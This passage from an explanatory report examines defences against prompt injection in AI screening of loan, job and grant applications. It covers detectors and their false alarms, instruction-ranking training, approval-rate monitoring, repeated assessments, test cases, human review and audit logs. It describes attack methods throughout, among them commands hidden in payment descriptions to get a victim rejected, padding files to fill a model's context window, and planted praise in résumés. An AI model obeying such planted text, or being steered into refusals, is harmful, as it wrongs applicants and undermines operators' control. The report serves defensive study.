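or about 9%. Rejecting every flagged application automatically would turn away 999 honest people to stop 95 dishonest ones. The assumed rate of attacks is realistic, since about 7 in 10,000 of the hireEZ résumés contained an instruction to a model.

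A much lower false-positive rate would make flags more reliable. Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, and it flagged three (0.09%), all of them false alarms. With that false-positive rate and the same 95% detection rate, about half of the employer's flagged applications would be malicious. Conference organisers had earlier reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them from the final versions or PhantomLint missed them.

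Two of those false alarms arose because the OCR software misread letters outside the English alphabet, and the third involved text that the authors had deliberately set in very small type. In hiring, false alarms from misread letters could fall mainly on people with foreign names, even if the overall rate looked acceptable.

The employer could instead have someone review the 1,094 flagged files, only about 1% of the total, or run a second detector on them. If that detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 90 malicious and 10 honest applications would remain flagged. Two real detectors would probably do worse, because both may misclassify the same text, such as code.

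### Getting someone else blocked

If a screen blocks any input that looks malicious, an attacker can easily use it to shut out somebody else. For example, an attacker could send a loan applicant a payment with a command in its description, which would then appear on the applicant's bank statement. A more accurate detector would make this attack more reliable, because it would be more likely to find the command, and the lender would then reject an applicant who did not write it.

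Deleting the planted passage and assessing the rest of the file avoids this. In the AgentDojo tests, PromptArmor raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 64% to between 69% and 76% with the three newer screening models. Deletion could in principle also remove legitimate text. The screening model may not quote the planted passage exactly, so PromptArmor's software allows any characters between the quoted words and deletes whatever lies between them. Keeping the original file lets a person check what the software removed.

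### A record of what the screen found

In April 2026, Bicakci proposed that public agencies keep such records when they use a model to help evaluate grant applications. An agency may want to keep its scoring criteria secret so that applicants can't tailor their writing to the model, but a rejected applicant should still be able to have the process checked. The proposed system has five steps.

1. Software calculates a hash of the original file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
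2. It converts the application to the standard form and calculates a second hash.
3. It looks for phrases that resemble instructions, invisible characters, unusual amounts of blank space and commands in the metadata. It lists what it finds in a report that becomes part of the assessment.
4. The model scores the application in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that even the computer's operator can't read. The processor signs a statement that identifies the model, criteria and prompt.
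5. The system signs the scores together with the hashes and the time. A panel of people receives this record and the original application, and makes the funding decision.

An auditor could then confirm that the agency used the approved model on the submitted file and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. The report in the third step would also give an applicant something specific to dispute after a false alarm. If a saboteur had altered the file before submission, the auditor could tell from the record that the planted text was already there, but not who had written it.

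Bicakci proposes a design but reports no experiment. He acknowledges that the record can't show whether a score was fair or correct, and that fixed rules won't find every hidden instruction. The conversion also happens outside the protected hardware, so an auditor would need to repeat it to check that it left nothing out.

The proposal uses a detected injection attempt as a factor in scoring the application, which could be unfair to honest applicants. At the rates in the hiring example, automatic penalties would affect about ten honest applicants for every dishonest one. A person should therefore read the flagged passage before it affects the score.

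### Training models to rank instructions

Screening leaves the application's own model as vulnerable as before. *LLM Security* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) divides defences into detection and prevention. Developers' main preventive method is to train models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above text from documents and software tools. They build training examples in which these sources conflict, such as a request to summarise a web page that contains a command, and reward the model for summarising the page without obeying the command. A warning in the prompt has a similar aim but gave uneven protection in the peer-review experiments.

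Such training can make agents poor at ordinary tasks, even when there is no attack. Shi and colleagues excluded SecAlign, one of the methods tested against blocker documents, from their comparison for this reason.

Newer training uses an automated attacker that keeps generating new injections for the model to resist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this approach raised resistance to indirect injection from 96.23% to 99.79% in the company's own tests. When users tried to override the operator's instructions, the model resisted 99.99% of the time.

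In tests by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded at least once within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Claude Opus 5 later did better, according to The Decoder, with an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures may come from different sets of attacks, so they may not be comparable.

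Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the model would meet, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 2.3%. Results in one setting also may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

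The Gray Swan attacks are designed to make an agent do something harmful, such as steal data or send money, so they don't show how often planted praise would add a few points to a CV's score. Ranking also doesn't stop a false claim in the CV from influencing the score, since the model must still use the CV as evidence about the candidate.

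## Detecting and limiting subverted decisions

Some planted text will get past any screen. According to *MetaPI* (2026), which tests defences for agents, PromptArmor, for example, may delete an obvious command but leave a malicious value elsewhere in the same text. The operator can then notice the attack only from its effect on the application's output.

Ordinary code can catch some bad outputs. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in the application's code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can recognise a leaked secret, but it can't detect a wrongful "approve" because the output looks exactly like a correct one. To find wrongful approvals, an operator has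 to compare the decision with something else, such as past decisions, a second decision on the same file or a person's judgement.

### Changes in the approval rate

Suppose a lender receives 400 loan applications a week and normally approves 60% of them. The rate varies from week to week because the applicants differ. If the applications are independent, its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.024

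or about 2.4 percentage points. The lender could set an alarm for any week in which the rate falls more than three standard errors below normal, to less than about 52.7%. Chance alone would set it off about once in 14 years.

An attack that rejects 30% of all applications, regardless of merit, cuts approvals to 42% and shows at once. One that rejects 5% cuts them to 57%, which would set off the weekly alarm only about one week in 25. The lender can detect smaller changes by combining several weeks. If *p* is the normal approval rate and *d* is the drop, the drop equals three standard errors after

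*n* = 9*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

applications. For a drop of 3 points, *n* is 2,400, or six weeks of applications. Even then the chance of an alarm is only about even, because the measured drop may be slightly smaller than 3 points.

An attack on one applicant never shows, since a single decision moves the weekly rate by only a quarter of a point.

Tracking approval rates separately for each group reveals narrower attacks. Suppose 40 of the 400 applicants are self-employed, and an altered policy cuts their approval rate from 60% to 30%. The overall rate falls only to 57%, but the alarm for this group, set at about 37%, would probably go off in the first week. The lender already has the data, so the main extra work is investigating false alarms. With 50 groups, chance would cause a false alarm about every 15 weeks. An advertising campaign that attracts weaker applicants could also lower a group's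 rate, so the lender still has to find out why it fell.

### Refusals and missing answers

The same method works for refusals. Frichette recommends setting an alert for sudden increases and keeping any session that repeatedly produces refusals in quarantine until somebody has cleaned it. If a lender's model normally declines to assess four applications a week, 20 in one week would be a clear warning. This method reveals forced refusals that affect many people, but it misses an isolated one.

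Some refusals are marked as successful requests, so the alert should count all applications without a usable decision, not just errors. The lender can check that the approvals, denials and files awaiting review add up to the 400 applications received. Counting by topic also helps, because the kettle company's ten unanswered questions a day about cracked handles are easy to miss in a total of 500 but stand out in a count of questions about handles.

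A model can also return a normal-looking verdict after reading only part of a file. ESET describes a malicious software package that repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before its harmful code, apparently to fill a model's context window. A scanner that cut the file short could return "safe" without triggering a refusal alert, so the application needs to record whether the model received the whole file.

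### Failing open and failing closed

An application fails open if it treats a missing answer as a pass, and fails closed if it treats one as a block.

If a system fails open, an attacker who wants something approved, such as a malware author, only needs to trigger a refusal. Failing closed helps attackers who want to obstruct other people. For example, a stranger can block someone's loan by sending them a payment with a description that makes the lender's model refuse, and a saboteur can stop the service by triggering refusals on every file. ESET also warns that attackers could steer agents towards actions that need human review, just to cause delays.

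Whether a system should fail open or fail closed depends on which mistake does more harm. A payment system should fail closed, because a late payment is usually easier to correct than a stolen one. A spam filter should probably fail open, because an extra advertisement does less harm than a lost job offer.

Operators face the same choice when a security check fails. MELON, a defence for agents, repeats each step with the user's task hidden. If the agent still proposes much the same action, the outside text probably caused it. If the second run fails, *MetaPI*'s version tries again and then stops with an error instead of letting the action through. Otherwise an attacker could disable the defence by making it crash.

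Sending unanswered cases to a person avoids both automatic mistakes, but only while staff can keep up.

### Repeating the decision without free text

A lender can test whether text in an application changed the model's decision by having the model assess the application twice, once with the whole file and once with only the fields that the lender has checked against an independent source, such as the credit score and existing debts. If the model approves the whole file but denies the application on the checked fields alone, a person should read the text that the second assessment left out.

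This check can reveal an attack on a single file even when the attack contains no command, as with hidden praise or a false note from the lender's staff. It won't reveal a false income that software has copied from the applicant's document into a trusted field. It also won't reveal an altered policy, because both assessments use that policy.

The second assessment doubles the number of model calls and flags honest applications whose text contains useful information. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) measured how much such text can improve predictions. With structured data alone, a model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding loan officers' written assessments raised this to between 65.9% and 68.9%, depending on how software converted the text into numbers. The officers worked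 for the lender, so applicants' own text may be less useful. However, *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) cites research in which even short descriptions improved predictions. The lender should therefore use the second assessment to choose files for review, not to replace the first.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on agents. Before an agent uses a tool, the software repeats the step with the outside text rewritten to keep its facts but weaken any instructions. If the agent no longer proposes a similar action, the software blocks the original one. None of the fixed attacks succeeded on any of the four models tested. Ordinary performance fell by about 3%, and token use roughly doubled. An attacker who knew the defence and adapted to it succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5–82.0% against other defences.

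He and colleagues excluded attacks that change only what a model writes, such as a biased paper review. A grader can't ignore the text it is grading, so this kind of comparison is harder to use on essays and papers. The operator could instead remove only hidden or suspicious passages and see whether the mark changes.

Even for agents, the comparison can mistake legitimate information for an attack. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without supplying her account number. The agent has to look up the number, so outside text properly affects the payment. In 24 constructed cases of this kind, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of matching unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

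Those cases were unusually hard because Ahad and colleagues built them around information the agent had to look up. In a separate test on 14 tasks, AttriGuard cut unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9% when outside text conflicted with the user's request. But a lender that blocked every flagged file would reject many honest applicants, because their payslips are supposed to influence the decision.

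### Asking a different model

Checking each decision with a second model from another developer can reveal planted text that works on only one of the two. It can also reveal a backdoor in one model, if a message containing the trigger arrives. In tests by Maloyan and Namiot on two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, attacks that worked on one also worked on the other in only 21–32% of attempts. Maloyan recommends comparing verdicts to find attacks that contain no command.

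Models tend to share mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that a decision is right than agreement among independent judges. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so upgrading both models may make the comparison less informative.

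These studies did not involve attacks, but the one on Colombian law suggests that when several models disagree, it is better to send the question to a person than to take a majority vote. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A person reviewing the disagreements could choose the correct answer even when only a minority of the models gave it.

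The operator pays for a second set of model calls and for the reviews. If the two models disagree on 8% of honest applications, the lender has 32 extra files to review each week. The comparison will still miss a forged payslip that both models accept as genuine, or a corrupted policy that both apply.

### Test cases with known answers

A lender can detect a corrupted policy by regularly submitting a fixed set of invented applications whose correct outcomes it knows. If it submits 60 that should all be approved, an attack that rejects 5% of applications at random has a 95% chance of rejecting at least one in a single run (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The same attack would take about six weeks to show in the approval rate, because real applicants vary.

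This assumes that the uncorrupted system approves all 60 every time. Applications near the threshold are the most sensitive to tampering, but their outcomes also vary most without it, so the lender first needs to measure that variation. The choice of test applications matters more than their number when the attack is narrow. If somebody changes the requirement for self-employed applicants from two years of accounts to five, a single self-employed test applicant with three years of accounts will reveal the change, while 60 salaried ones will not.

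Testers can also plant text in test files to check whether a system is vulnerable. This does not show whether anyone is attacking the system, and it is most useful before a new model or prompt goes into service. *ResumeShield* (2026) pairs each synthetic résumé that contains planted text with a clean copy. An attack counts as successful if the model follows the planted instruction, if the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100, or if the verdict improves to the best category. The 10-point margin excludes small random changes. Some of the planted instructions avoid the wording that the detector was built to catch, because otherwise the test would measure only how well the detector recognises that wording.

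The test cases are easy to run, but somebody has to write them and update them whenever the policy changes. The software also has to keep the invented applicants out of the lender's statistics and make sure none receives a loan. An insider who knows the test files could write a malicious rule that exempts them, so the people who edit the policy shouldn't have access to them. Even secret test cases can't reveal text planted in a real applicant's file or a backdoor whose trigger the lender doesn't know.

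### Random checks by people

A person who checks the original documents may find a forged payslip or a persuasive lie that every model accepted. If the lender picks the files for review at random, an attacker can't arrange to avoid the check. The reviewer should see the extracted text beside the original page, in case some of the text is hidden on the page.

Rare attacks require large samples. If a share *r* of files contains planted text, the number needed for a 95% chance of including at least one is

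*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*)

Of the hireEZ résumés that Zhang and colleagues examined, about 1% contained hidden text and 7 in 10,000 contained an instruction. If planted text were as common in loan applications, the lender would need to check about 300 files to find any hidden text and 4,300 to find an instruction. At 20 files a week, that would take 15 weeks for hidden text and about four years for an instruction. At half an hour per file, the checks would take ten hours of staff time a week. Random checks are therefore better for estimating how common manipulation is than for catching a particular attacker.

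### Whether reviewers correct the model

People often follow bad automated advice, even when they could have worked out the answer themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Some could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the wrong answer on some puzzles. When participants consulted it on those puzzles, they followed the wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Participants without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles it would answer correctly and 31.5% of those it would answer wrongly, whether or not they consulted it.

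Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates without AI, but adopted a biased system's preference in either direction. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that they followed it up to 90% of the time. Even people who rated the AI's advice as poor shifted their choices considerably. But the candidates were equally qualified, so following the recommendation never meant choosing a worse one. Recruiters might resist more if the model recommended someone plainly unsuitable.

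Feedback makes people much less likely to accept an assistant's wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer difficult questions, discuss some of them with an assistant and then answer again. An assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time without feedback, but 21% of the time when they learned the right answer after each conversation. Conversations were more persuasive than short written hints, so a loan officer who sees only a one-line recommendation may be harder to sway.

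Loan officers rarely get such feedback. They may learn months later that an approval was wrong, when the borrower stops paying, and they may never learn that a rejected applicant would have repaid. The lender can provide some feedback by adding manipulated test cases to the review queue and telling officers afterwards which ones they missed. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, cash rewards and instant feedback raised the rejection of wrong advice from 20% to 42%, though people still followed more than half of it.

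Experienced staff may do better than these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found excessive reliance on automated advice and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Three of the nine did too, and those three found much weaker evidence of over-reliance. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real hiring platform produced lists of candidates that were fairer to both sexes than the AI's lists, and that more deliberation made them fairer still. That study measured gender balance, not resistance to manipulated advice, but it supports giving reviewers enough time.

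The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. A lender should expect more manipulated decisions to go uncorrected if a loan officer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to overrule it.

A reviewer could also judge the file before seeing the model's recommendation. This isn't enough if the reviewer can then change the verdict, since Jones and colleagues' participants had also given an answer before the assistant persuaded them. The software should save the first verdict and send any disagreement with the model to a second person. This takes more staff time than approving recommendations, but without these steps the review may add little protection.

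### Reversing wrong decisions

Suppose the lender discovers after six weeks that an altered policy has been rejecting 5% of its applications. It has received 2,400 applications and would normally have approved 1,440, so the attack has wrongly rejected about 72 people. To find them, the lender can rerun all 1,032 rejected applications with the correct policy. If the rerun also reverses 2% of the other rejections, as it might without any attack, staff will have about 90 files to review.

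The rerun is possible only if the lender has kept the right records:

- the original files, so that staff can look for hidden text and extract the contents again
- the exact input to the model, including the policy, prompt and outside records, such as the credit report as it stood that day
- the model's version and settings, along with its answer
- any later change to the decision, with the name of the person who made it

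The lender may no longer have access to the old model if its developer has withdrawn it. A newer model might approve more people simply because it is more lenient. The lender could measure how much of the change comes from the model by using the new one to rerun a sample of decisions made before the attack.

Incomplete logs can make it impossible to establish what went wrong. *AgentTriage* (2026) presents software that replays the record of an agent's actions and identifies which protection failed. If required evidence is missing, the software reports the cause as unknown. Detailed records also create a risk, because a store of bank statements and payslips is a target for thieves. The lender needs to restrict access and delete the files once the period for corrections and appeals has passed.

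The people who control the records of a decision may also have subverted it. Bicakci proposes a log that makes any later deletion or alteration detectable, and recommends that an independent body hold the list of approved models and scoring rules. Otherwise an agency could be checking its decisions against a list it had changed. Reviewers would also record their disagreements with the model, which could show that the model repeatedly misjudges certain applications.

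A rerun can identify a wrongly approved loan, but it can't recover money the borrower has already spent. The lender can leave time between approval and payment for the second assessment and any human review. This delays honest borrowers, so a lender might reserve it for large loans or files in which the text changed the decision.

An appeal may be the only way to discover an attack on a single applicant, because the applicant can recognise a false figure that looks normal to everyone else. The reviewer needs the original documents, whether or not the law requires an appeal route. If the appeal succeeds, the lender should search other files for the same text or error, since other applicants may not have noticed it. Applicants don't appeal when they get the loan they wanted, so the lender needs to include approvals in its random checks.
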